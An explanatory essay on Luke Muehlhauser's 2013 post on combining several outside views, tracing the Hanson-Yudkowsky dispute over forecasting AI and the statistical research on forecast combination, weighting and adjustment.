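# Muehlhauser's "Model Combination and Adjustment" and the use of many outside views in forecasting

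## Inside views, outside views and the dispute over AI up to 2013

"Model Combination and Adjustment" is a short post that Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published on the forum LessWrong in July 2013. For things that are hard to forecast, Muehlhauser advised combining several models and then adjusting the result, rather than looking for the one correct "outside view". The background to this advice was a five-year-old dispute about artificial intelligence, in which people appealed to the same findings from psychology but reached incompatible forecasts.

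The terms come from that psychology. An *inside view* is a forecast based on reasoning about how the particular case works, including the steps of the plan, who will carry them out and what might go wrong. An *outside view* is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, ignoring the details of this one. The *reference class* is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. Someone renovating a kitchen can take an inside view by adding up the days the plumber and tiler will need, or an outside view by asking how long the neighbours' renovations took.

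### Where the distinction came from

In a 1979 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky separated information about the task at hand from information about how long similar tasks took, according to *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The planning fallacy is the habit of trusting one's own schedule while knowing that most similar projects run late. The names "inside view" and "outside view" go back to an episode that Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, calls embarrassing.

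In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team on a curriculum about judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how many months they needed to complete a draft for the Ministry of Education. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long comparable teams had needed from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Asked whether this team had an advantage over the others, the expert said it was, if anything, slightly below average. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

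The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the story from Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), a paper on how organisations take risks. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* argues that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The expert in the story is the best illustration, because he had the seven-to-ten-year figure in his memory when he wrote down his own estimate, and it did not occur to him to use it.

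One anecdote is weak evidence, but experiments support the same conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI and one of the main parties to the dispute over AI, describes two of them in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In the first, researchers asked one group of people to describe where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and this group expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who only had to say when they would be done, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so planning in detail made people more optimistic without making them finish sooner. In the second study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day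 before the deadline.

Buehler and colleagues found the same with higher stakes. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average, the students predicted they would submit in 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who still had not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had given assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers had students connect their past experience with the new prediction.

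In that paper, the students' predictions correlated with their actual times at 0.77, so those who expected to take longer tended to do so. Their inside views were badly biased but still informative, and a forecaster who ignored them entirely would lose that information. One reason the paper gives for people's failure to use their own history is that it is often hard to decide which past experiences count as similar. This is a minor difficulty in predicting when a thesis will be finished, but it turned out to be most of the problem in forecasting AI.

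Yudkowsky uses sampling to explain why a forecast can improve when the forecaster ignores some information. Suppose a student plans to finish an assignment 8 days early. She planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early, and a few hundred records of other students look much the same. A forecaster can predict that she will finish one day early without understanding how she works, because her next assignment is like one more ball from a barrel that has already produced a great many similar balls. The inference is justified because the past cases are numerous and resemble the new case about as closely as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky is entirely in favour of the outside view under these conditions.

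### Hanson's growth modes

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. The intelligence explosion is the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off a run of improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. According to Hanson's summary, the two agreed on a lot, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

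Hanson's outside view came from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a few exponential curves to 54 estimates of total world output going back two million years, the early ones inferred from population. Within each "growth mode", output doubles at a fixed interval until a faster mode takes over. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, but noted that brain size is not obviously a kind of output. The May 2000 revision contains two fits.

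| Growth mode | Simple sum: began to dominate | Simple sum: doubling time | Flexible fit: began to dominate | Flexible fit: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 4856 BC | 909 years |
| (no clear interpretation) | 1730 | 58 years | – | – |
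| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 2020 | 6.3 years |

The simple sum adds the curves together. Hanson preferred the flexible fit, which combines two modes $x$ and $y$ as $(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$. A large $a$ makes the switch from one mode to the other abrupt, and an $a$ near zero makes it very gradual. The fitted move to industry is gradual and still unfinished, which is why the underlying doubling time is 6.3 years even though the economy at the time was doubling about every 15 years.

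Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next jump in speed would be about as large as one of the earlier jumps. In the flexible fit, the doubling time halved 7.3 times between brains and hunting, 7.9 times between hunting and farming, and 7.2 times between farming and industry. Halving 6.3 years that many times again gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The jumps in the simple sum vary much more, from 1.9 to 8.1 halvings, and the same procedure gives a doubling time between 0.05 years (about 18 days) and 4 years.

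Even with one author, one data set and one reference class, the forecast ranges from two weeks to as much as four years depending on how the curves join. The flexible fit's total squared error was only 8.5% smaller than the simple sum's, and it did worse in Hanson's own backtest. From the data up to 1900, the simple sum implied that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, while the flexible fit implied 22-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold. Hanson fairly notes that the flexible fit got the speed of the industrial mode right and mainly missed its date, but the result gives little reason to trust a forecast to the nearest week.

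Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time also changed between publications. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message from June 1998, Hanson (1998) put it between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version of the growth-modes paper has a doubling time "measured in days, not years". In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gave a range of a week to a month. He derived this range by speeding up a 15-year doubling time between 60- and 250-fold, but that calculation gives about three weeks to three months. Starting from the 6.3-year figure would give roughly a week to a month.

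In a 2010 post, Yudkowsky gives Hanson's number as one to two weeks, close to the preferred fit. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes "a week to a month" from Hanson's blog and elsewhere cites the growth-modes paper for "between a month and a year". The month-to-a-year range does not appear in the May 2000 revision. It looks more like the result of Hanson's 1998 paper on an economy with machine workers, which Yudkowsky summarises as implying doubling times on the order of months.

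When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson gave that a probability of a quarter to a half.

### Reference class tennis

Hanson had presented the growth modes in a June 2008 blog post as an outside view of the "singularity", a loose term for a drastic break in history that machine intelligence might bring. He added that people who know that outside views work better use inside views anyway, partly to show off what they know, and that readers should expect excuses for treating the singularity as an exception.

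A LessWrong user who posted as taw then took an outside view, putting the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and giving that class a success rate of 0%. On this view, there was nothing to forecast, and anyone who objected was merely indulging in an inside view.

Yudkowsky said in the 2010 post that if he had to choose a reference class, he would pick enormous changes in the nature of optimization (his word for any process that searches out improbable, effective designs). The class has two earlier members, the beginning of life and the time when human designers began to outdo evolution. Its lesson is that people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up looking absurdly conservative. The class fits the event he expected, in which one AI improves itself rapidly while the rest of the economy does not.

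The classes lead to forecasts of an economy that doubles every few weeks, no transformation at all, and a sudden local break. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, used another class, the record of Moore's law, under which computing power keeps doubling on schedule. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute, in which each side insists on its own class, "reference class tennis". The outside view has no rule for choosing a class. Hindsight will not vindicate the method either, because whatever happens, people will say afterwards that AI was like farming, the origin of life, or the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel, without having known it beforehand.

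The classes are probably not equally bad. Although taw's has by far the most members, it groups things by how they sound to a sceptic. The same method in 1900 would have put powered flight in a class with no successes. The members of Hanson's class at least have a measurable quantity in common, but there are only four of them and they differ greatly from one another. Yudkowsky's class has only two members. No version of the AI question has a reference class nearly as uniform as the student essays.

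Yudkowsky's main complaint is that Hanson's growth data are an interesting argument for fast growth but don't justify ignoring other evidence. In his view, the only support for ignoring it came from studies of shoppers and students, whose circumstances have little to do with the future of AI.

Hanson replied in the comments that the charge was unfair. He said he had spent more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments, long after the June 2008 post, and that warning that a kind of argument tends to be weak is different from trying to end a conversation. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end discussions, but maintained that this post had. Both seem right, since the post does cast doubt in advance on the motives of anyone who disagrees, but Hanson went on to debate Yudkowsky for months.

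### Causal reasoning and vetted abstractions

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had favored the outside view for cases that resemble many others and where people are prone to optimism. He had also suggested two alternatives for new kinds of events on which reference classes fail. When every part is precisely predictable, as with a moon rocket, engineers can calculate an outcome nobody has ever seen. When the underlying causes themselves have changed, he proposed a *weak inside view*, which means reasoning about the causes but drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the support strongly favors one side. For example, a forecaster could conclude that things should speed up, but not that the doubling time should fall by half.

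His favourite example is a conversation with Kurzweil in 2001. Kurzweil had a chart on which Moore's law ran smoothly through the point where a $1,000 computer matches a human brain, and on to the point where it matches a billion of them. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the same curve past the arrival of minds that powerful. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was exactly what would keep the trend going, and suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the minds improving them got smarter. (Yudkowsky is careful to say that this was an off-the-cuff answer.)

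The two rates need not match, because Moore's law was the work of human engineers thinking at human speed. If those engineers ran on the computers they design, a naive extrapolation would show progress accelerating. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 because the engineers would then think twice as fast, and the next 4.5, with speed becoming infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe that number, and physical limits would intervene anyway, but he does think progress would accelerate. A mind sped up a millionfold would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be very odd if such minds still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

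In the 2013 paper he ties this to the *Lucas critique* in economics. In the 1970s economists had a well-measured relationship, the Phillips curve, in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. When the US Federal Reserve tried to lower unemployment by tolerating more inflation, employers and workers changed their expectations and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a policy change, a forecaster needs to model whatever stays constant through it. For Yudkowsky, growth curves are like the Phillips curve, and the change is in the speed and design of the minds doing the work.

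Hanson rejected the choice between shallow trends and deep causes. Every forecast relies on abstractions, he argued, descriptions that keep some details and drop others, and an abstraction that is good for one purpose can be useless for another. For example, a hammer's mass and volume help someone judge how hard it is to carry, but not how it would look as a wall decoration, which depends on its colour and texture. Because new abstractions are far too easy to invent, he thought people should test them on familiar problems, where mistakes show up, before applying them to the distant future. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics in this way, whereas Yudkowsky's concepts of optimization and recursive self-improvement were largely his own, and few other analysts had tried them on anything.

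This is a better argument than the one about showing off, and Yudkowsky never fully answered it. In 2013 he granted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that postulating hidden curves leaves a lot of room for error. But he replied that sticking to what is well measured also produces error, in a predictable direction. Hanson's scenario relied on emulations, which are software copies of human brains, so its growth came from having more minds. Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger and better-designed minds would all push growth further up. Hanson responded that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean thinking it negligible.

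The obvious way to settle this would be to check how surface trends have done against causal arguments when the two conflicted. Yudkowsky raised this question in 2008 but could not think of a clear historical case. A reader offered some in the comments on *The Weak Inside View*. The reader said that people who had bet on computing to progress faster or slower than Moore's law, such as Ted Nelson with his hypertext project Xanadu, had done badly, and people who followed the graph had done well. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to resolve this sort of disagreement systematically. The examples favour trends, but only over decades in which the engineers were human, and he expected that to change.

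He was still in that position in 2013. He wrote that when two people disagreed about causes, he had some idea how to proceed: see how simple and regular the proposed causes were, and check them against the evidence. But he did not know what to do when they brought different reference classes, each with an answer that everyone was supposed to just accept.

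## The 2013 proposal: combine several models, then adjust

Muehlhauser proposed using several reference classes instead of choosing one. A forecaster can combine Hanson's, Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's, give more weight to those that seem more trustworthy, and then adjust the result for anything important they all leave out. *Model Combination and Adjustment* contains no formulas and its main example is a restaurant, but the idea comes from statistical research going back to the 1960s.

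### The procedure

Muehlhauser begins with the easier cases. An outside view works best when past cases have a causal structure similar to that of the new one. For example, someone writing a textbook much like others should find out how long those took. An inside view works best when the forecaster understands the causes well and knows of very few similar cases, as with the first moon landing.

Some questions meet neither condition, because the thing being forecast seems to work differently from everything else and nobody understands it well. For these, Yudkowsky recommended the weak inside view, and Hanson recommended sticking to concepts that had proved useful elsewhere. Yudkowsky had also complained that people who rely entirely on one reference class get answers more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, and Hanson had denied claiming that there was one true analogy. Muehlhauser took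 both remarks as reasons not to rely on a single class, and proposed using several, weighted by how relevant they seem.

Muehlhauser does not present this as new. He cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on looking at things from "many different angles", and Jonah Sinick, another LessWrong writer, on "many weak arguments". In *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, Sinick considers how to tell whether a feature of one example carries over to another. He used to look for one class whose members all have the feature, then check that the other example belonged to it. He now tries to go through many unrelated classes and count how many contain both examples. Muehlhauser also cites Christiano's *Beware brittle arguments* (2013), Nate Silver's election forecasts, venture capitalists, and the "foxes" who did best in Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting.

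In an earlier blog post, *Are Meta Views Outside Views?*, Hanson had suggested a simpler method, which was to do the best you can with an inside view and an outside view separately, then combine the results in some simple way. His method includes the inside view from the start, whereas Muehlhauser uses it only to correct the result at the end.

In his example, a visitor to San Francisco wants to predict which restaurant's food she will enjoy most. Yelp reviews, her friend Jade's opinion, and her usual preference for Asian food each give her an outside view. She weights these views by how reliably each predicts her enjoyment and chooses Osha Thai.

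These weights come from experience, since she can remember whether Jade's past recommendations were good. Earlier in the post, Muehlhauser instead describes weighting by relevance. The two methods probably agree for restaurants. But nobody has a record of how well growth modes or Moore's law predict the arrival of machine intelligence, so someone forecasting AI can weight them only by judging their relevance.

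Then somebody gives the visitor a miracle fruit, which contains a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. She no longer expects to enjoy Osha Thai much, however good its reviews are, and tries some tabasco sauce instead to see if it tastes sweet. Few adjustments are better justified, because she knows how the fruit works and how long the effect lasts, and her models didn't already account for it, since the Yelp reviewers had presumably not eaten the fruit. Muehlhauser says that adjusting takes some knowledge of the subject and a lot of care. He also allows an adjustment when the combined models leave out a base rate, such as how much she enjoys restaurant food in general.

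Finally, Muehlhauser wanted people to say "an outside view" or "some outside views" instead of "the outside view". Talking about "the" outside view favours one reference class, so people become overconfident in it and forget that they might have the wrong model. It can also end a conversation, whereas people with several outside views can discuss how much weight each deserves. One commenter compared this to the way mathematicians say "an algebraic closure" of the rational numbers, which reminds them that they have made a choice. Muehlhauser's evidence that wording affects thought was research on gender-neutral language. A later commenter doubted, without having checked, that this research had survived psychology's replication crisis, but the advice makes sense without it.

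### Why combined forecasts have smaller errors

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either. Suppose that two forecasts are each right on average, with typical errors of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and that a forecaster gives weight $w$ to one and $1-w$ to the other. The combined forecast then has an error variance (its average squared error) of

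$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 1 if the forecasts always miss together and 0 if their misses have nothing to do with each other.

If both forecasts typically miss by 10 and get equal weight, the combined forecast typically misses by about 7.1 when the errors are uncorrelated, because an overestimate in one often offsets an underestimate in the other. At a correlation of 0.8 it misses by 9.5, so combining helps very little. Adding more forecasts doesn't help much either if every pair has a correlation of 0.8. An average of ten misses by 9.1, and the error never falls below 8.9, however many are averaged.

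Muehlhauser does not discuss correlation between models, but it matters a lot for his examples. If Jade picks restaurants by reading Yelp, her opinion adds little to the reviews. According to *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), this happens whenever experts exchange information before they report, because each forecast then contains part of the others. In the AI example, Hanson's growth modes and Kurzweil's Moore's law both extrapolate from a past in which humans did all the thinking. If Yudkowsky is right that this will change, both forecasts will fail for the same reason.

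Correlation also affects the weights. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting*, gives the best weight on the forecast with error $\sigma_1$, which in the notation above is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If one forecast typically misses by 10, another misses by 20, and their errors are uncorrelated, the worse forecast should still get a weight of 20%, which lowers the combined error to 8.9. At a correlation of 0.5 it should get no weight, and at 0.8 its best weight is minus 33%. So a forecaster who weights each reference class only by how good it looks on its own can get the weights badly wrong.

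Even with a track record, the best weights are hard to find. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, point out that the usual formula treats the weights as fixed, although in practice people estimate them from data. Estimating them adds error, so the supposedly optimal weights can do worse than equal ones. In the example with two uncorrelated errors of 10, an estimated weight that is typically off by 0.2 raises the combined error from 7.1 to 7.6.

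This assumes that the forecasts are right on average. Averaging doesn't remove a bias they share, so if ten schedules for a kitchen renovation are all too optimistic, their average will be too.

Bates and Granger give an example in which the models' biases differ. They forecast the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965 with a straight-line trend and an exponential trend. Clements reports a later reanalysis in which the straight line had a total squared error of 263.3 and the exponential 84.4. A combination with 16% of the weight on the straight line got 78.8, so adding the worse model improved on the better one, though no forecaster could have known at the time that this weight was the best. But the exponential trend usually forecast too much output, and correcting it for its average past error reduced its total squared error to 77.0. Once both models had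 this correction, no mixture with positive weights beat the exponential on its own.

In this case a simple adjustment helped slightly more than combining did. Statisticians can also do both. According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), a correction can improve any combination, including one with poor weights. Muehlhauser similarly proposed combining models first and then adjusting, but his adjustment relies on a person's sense of what the models missed rather than on statistics.

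### Why "combination" and not "averaging"

Muehlhauser explains in a technical note that he chose the term "model combination" over "model averaging". Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by the probability that this model is the single correct one. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls it "soft model selection" because the weights only express doubt about which model to pick. As data comes in, the doubt disappears and one model ends up with all the weight.

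Minka illustrates the problem with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle alone is a mediocre rule for classifying points, but an equal vote among all three is always right. Bayesian model averaging gradually puts all its weight on the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so it gets worse with more data. The same would happen with two rules whose error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

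The remedy is to ask which combination of models is correct, rather than which single model is. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* on 50 classification data sets, using ten decision trees as the models. They compared it with bagging, in which every tree gets one vote, and boosting, in which training gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

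| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |
| Single decision tree | 82.37% |
| Bagging | 82.79% |
| Boosting | 83.62% |
| Bayesian model combination, weights from a fixed grid | 83.93% |
| Bayesian model combination, weights from random sampling | 84.02% |

Averaging did worse than a single tree, partly because it gives much more weight to slightly more accurate models. On 100 examples, a model with 95% accuracy gets 17 times the weight of a model with 94%. The differences between the methods are small, though, and model combination's lead over boosting was not statistically significant. Two data sets account for about 70% of the gap between averaging and bagging. When Monteith and colleagues built a problem in which one model was exactly right, averaging had an error of 0.006, compared with 0.071 for bagging.

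For AI, Bayesian model averaging would mean asking how likely Hanson's class is to be correct, which is the question that reference class tennis never settles. Combining classes doesn't require thinking that any of them is correct. But Monteith and colleagues' program could learn its weights from examples with known answers, and people forecasting AI have no such examples. Muehlhauser's "combination" can still be a weighted average. The arithmetic can be the same as in Bayesian model averaging, but the weights don't represent the probability that each class is correct.

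### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that a new technology will reach the market within ten years, and has three reference classes. In the first, 5% of technologies reached the market in that time, in the second 20%, and in the third 50%. The forecaster trusts the most pessimistic class most and gives the three classes weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

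The simplest method is a linear average: 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 18.5%. Another is to convert each probability to odds, average the logarithms of the odds with the same weights, and convert back, which gives about 13%. The second result is lower because averaging log-odds gives more influence to probabilities near 0% or 100%, in this case the 5%. This is a problem for taw's class, which has a success rate of 0%. Any weight on it forces a log-odds average to 0%, while a 20% weight on it in a linear average would lower the forecast by only a fifth. Muehlhauser does not say which method to use.

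Suppose a working prototype then appears. The forecaster judges that a prototype is three times as likely to appear if the technology will succeed in time as if it won't. To adjust, the forecaster multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio of 3.

| Method | Before the prototype | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average, then adjust | 18.5% | 40% |
| Adjust each class, then take the linear average | 18.5% | 35% |
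| Log-odds average, in either order | 13% | 31% |

So the same classes, weights and evidence give anything from 31% to 40%, depending on choices that most people would make without noticing.

A worse problem arises if the forecaster already knew about the prototype when choosing the weights. Suppose the weights would have been 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without it, for a linear average of 12.5%. The prototype made the optimistic classes seem more relevant, so the forecaster chose 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead and got 18.5%. Multiplying the odds by 3 then counts the prototype twice and gives 40%, as if the likelihood ratio were nearly 5. Counting it once, by multiplying the odds for the original 12.5% by 3, gives 30%.

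This mistake is easy to make because people usually know something about the case before they choose reference classes. It doesn't arise in the miracle fruit example, where the visitor settled on a restaurant before eating the fruit. With AI, what people know about current systems probably affects which classes seem relevant to them, and they then use the same knowledge again to adjust.

### Who chooses the weights

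A reader of the post asked whether combining many outside views amounts to taking an inside view, because choosing and weighting the classes means reasoning about how the thing works. Another reader agreed, and added that the same is true of picking a single favourite class. In the worked example, swapping the weights on the 5% and 50% classes moves the linear average from 18.5% to 32%, so people who used to argue about the right class can argue about the right weights instead. This is still some progress, because the disagreement is smaller and easier to state.

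Hanson's earlier post leads to a different answer. He thought useful judgments about which view to trust would mostly be outside views themselves, comparing the choice with similar past choices. That works when there is a record of such choices, but Hanson doubted that people knew much about which kind of view works better for which topics.

A third reader replied that forecasters should fix the set beforehand, for example by deciding how to choose ten experts before formulating the question. This prevents people from choosing classes for the answers those classes imply, and it suits someone who makes many similar forecasts. It helps much less with AI, where everyone in the dispute already knew what each class implied. The result also depends on who compiles the list. Weak comparisons are easy to invent, and someone whose friends all expect rapid progress will hear many more that support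 that view, so an average over their list will mostly reflect their friends' opinions.

### Growth curves that are all true

Yudkowsky raises a deeper objection in the 2013 paper that Muehlhauser quotes. He lists several kinds of growth that might bear on how fast an AI could improve itself. In chess, exponentially more computing power gives only linear gains in playing strength. Chip makers spend exponentially more on research, but computing power grows faster than the spending. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take evolution ten times as long as the step before it.

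Yudkowsky wanted one causal model that explains all of these curves, rather than a weighting of them as competing reference classes. He thinks the curves are all true at the same time, about different things. He also thinks that how often each type of curve has occurred is little evidence about AI, because AI's curve isn't picked at random from those types. For chess, a causal model would separate the effect of computing power from the effect of the time engineers spend on the algorithms. The program Deep Rybka 3 had about a fifth of the computing speed of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, but its rating was about 500 points higher. A single curve of progress in chess would hide the contribution of better algorithms.

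Granger's later work gives Yudkowsky some support. Clements describes a 1989 argument by Granger that averaging forecasts is not as good as putting all the forecasters' information into one model. Suppose three builders all know that similar jobs take 10 months, and each also knows about a different problem that will add 3 months. Each builder forecasts 13 months, so the average is 13, but someone who knew about all three problems would forecast 19. The average includes the full 10 months that all the builders know about, but only a third of the delay that each one alone knows about.

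Still, adding up the problems requires knowing how they fit together. Yudkowsky did not have a model that did this for AI, and he presented building one as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, forecasters have to do something with the separate facts. Anyone with two plausible causal models also has to decide how much to trust each, which is model combination again. His objection is stronger against averaging the curves themselves than against averaging the probabilities people reach after thinking about each curve, because a mixture of chess ratings and chip speeds doesn't describe anything.

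### The Moore's law example

Muehlhauser's main example of a successful inside view was the end of Moore's law for serial speed, the rate at which a processor carries out one step after another. Serial speed had grown steadily for decades, but the trend broke down in 2004. He wrote that someone extrapolating the trend would have missed this, while someone who understood energy use and heat could have predicted a breakdown around 2005. A reader suspected hindsight and asked whether anyone had actually predicted it. Muehlhauser had a researcher check, and the findings are in the comments to *Model Combination and Adjustment*.

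The researcher found that engineers had understood very early that transistors leak current as they shrink, which wastes power and produces heat. The 1974 paper that first described how well transistors scale noted that one kind of leakage would not scale with them. A 1995 paper predicted that leakage would stay manageable until 2004. The industry's official roadmaps warned of a "Red Brick Wall" of problems without known solutions, which might arrive between 2003 and 2005.

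But the researcher found only people who warned that the wall might stop progress, and nobody who predicted that it would. The roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 projected clock speeds that turned out far too high. The 2005 edition had speeds growing by about 17% a year through 2022, and the 2007 edition cut this to about 8%. Over ten years, the first rate would make chips almost five times as fast, and the second about twice as fast. The 2007 edition was also the first to include the maximum allowable power in its list of reasons why clock speeds could not keep up their old pace. The roadmaps describe these figures as targets, though, not predictions.

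The inside view got the cause and the approximate date right, but it could not show whether engineers would find a way around the problem, as they often had before. When the researcher asked Robert Dennard, the lead author of the 1974 paper, whether the old projections had been wishful thinking, he declined to judge, saying, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." A sensible forecaster in 2001 would have given real weight to both the trend and the leakage problem. The example therefore supports combining models better than it supports relying on an inside view, which is what Muehlhauser used it for.

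## What forecasting research shows about combining and adjusting

A commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment* asked whether anyone had data on when the inside view predicts better and when the outside view does. Few studies compare the two directly, but many test one of Muehlhauser's two steps. The evidence for combining is strong, while the evidence on adjusting is thinner and more mixed, because people often know something that a formula leaves out and then give it too much weight.

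### How much combining helps

Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and called the results "virtually unanimous". Combining made forecasts more accurate whether they came from experts, economic models or extrapolated trends. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, found that across 30 comparisons, a simple average had errors 12.5% smaller on average than the typical forecast in it, with gains ranging from about 3% to 24%. The formula for combined errors gives a 12.5% gain for five equally good forecasts whose errors have a correlation of about 0.7, so the forecasts in these studies probably shared a lot of their mistakes.

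Beating the typical forecast is a low standard. An average beats its best component only some of the time, so someone who knows in advance which method is best may do better by using it alone. But forecasters usually don't know which method is best. Armstrong describes a 1998 study by Meade and Islam that applied seven extrapolation methods to 47 data sets on the spread of technologies. The combined forecast was more accurate than the method that had best fitted the past data in 77% of cases.

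Combining forecasts helps more when the forecasts differ more. In a study of company earnings, averaging two sets of analysts' judgments reduced the error by 0.6%, averaging two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, and averaging a judgment with an extrapolation reduced it by 5.2%. This supports Hanson's suggestion of including an inside view from the start, since an argument about causes is likely to go wrong in different ways from a trend line.

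The gains also tend to be larger when the future is harder to predict. In one set of 617 monthly series, combining two forecasts reduced the error by 4.1% at nine months ahead and by 10.1% at 18 months. In a study of earnings forecasts, averaging reduced the average error from 66.0% to 57.6% where analysts disagreed most, and from 14.7% to 12.6% where they largely agreed. Armstrong also reports an exception, a public warehouse where combining helped more with the steadier series. A combined forecast can be the best one available and still be bad. Where analysts disagreed most about earnings, the averaged forecasts were still off by more than half on average.

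The largest test of this kind since Armstrong wrote is the M4 competition, in which teams forecast 100,000 time series. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, had an error almost 10% lower than the organisers' benchmark, which was a simple combination. The runner-up combined eight methods and used machine learning to set their weights. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the benchmark.

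### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Muehlhauser proposed weighting reference classes by how relevant they seem. In practice, forecasters who give every forecast the same weight often do better than those who calculate weights from past accuracy. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports this result repeatedly across more than 50 years of research. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight average came third on the yearly series, against far more elaborate methods. Economists call the success of equal weights the "forecast combination puzzle" because calculated weights should do better in theory.

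The usual explanation, which Claeskens and colleagues proved, is that estimating weights adds its own errors. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, reached it earlier by simulating forecasts and re-examining an older study. They also supported the common advice to ignore correlations between errors when setting weights. Clemen likewise reports that weights based on estimated correlations did badly in competitions in the 1970s and 1980s. Forecasters rarely know the correlation well enough to use the negative weights that are sometimes optimal in theory.

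*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation. Most of the uncertainty comes from fitting the individual models, and it can obscure the effect of the weights. Two combinations of the same models therefore perform about equally well unless their weights are surprisingly far apart. The explanations conflict in theory, but both imply that a forecaster has little to gain from choosing between a weight of 30% and 40% for a reference class.

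Unequal weights do better than equal ones when there is plenty of evidence about which forecasts are good. Armstrong gives examples from short-term weather forecasts, company earnings and river flow after rainfall. In the rainfall study, an equal-weight average reduced the error by 9.4% and weights based on past accuracy reduced it by 14.6%. The runner-up in M4 learned its weights from thousands of series.

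The experiment most relevant to Muehlhauser's proposal is Fischer and Harvey's from 1999, in which people used their own judgment to combine forecasts from four forecasters. People who got good feedback about each forecaster's accuracy beat an equal-weight average, but people who got poor feedback did worse than that average. The restaurant visitor has good feedback about Jade, but AI forecasters have almost none about their reference classes, so weighting those classes by how relevant they feel will probably do worse than weighting them equally.

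In the earlier worked example, with reference classes at 5%, 20% and 50%, equal weights would give 25% instead of 18.5%. But equal weights make the list of classes matter more. If someone adds another class that resembles the pessimistic one and also gives 5%, the average falls to 20% without any real new information. *Forecast combinations* describes a method that addresses this with two screens. The first drops any forecast that does worse than a naive benchmark, and the second drops forecasts whose errors closely match another's. Both screens need past results, but a forecaster who has none can still ask whether two classes are the same argument.

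For topics that stir strong feelings, Armstrong also recommends choosing the weights before looking at the forecasts. A reader of Muehlhauser's post similarly wanted to fix the list of reference classes in advance.

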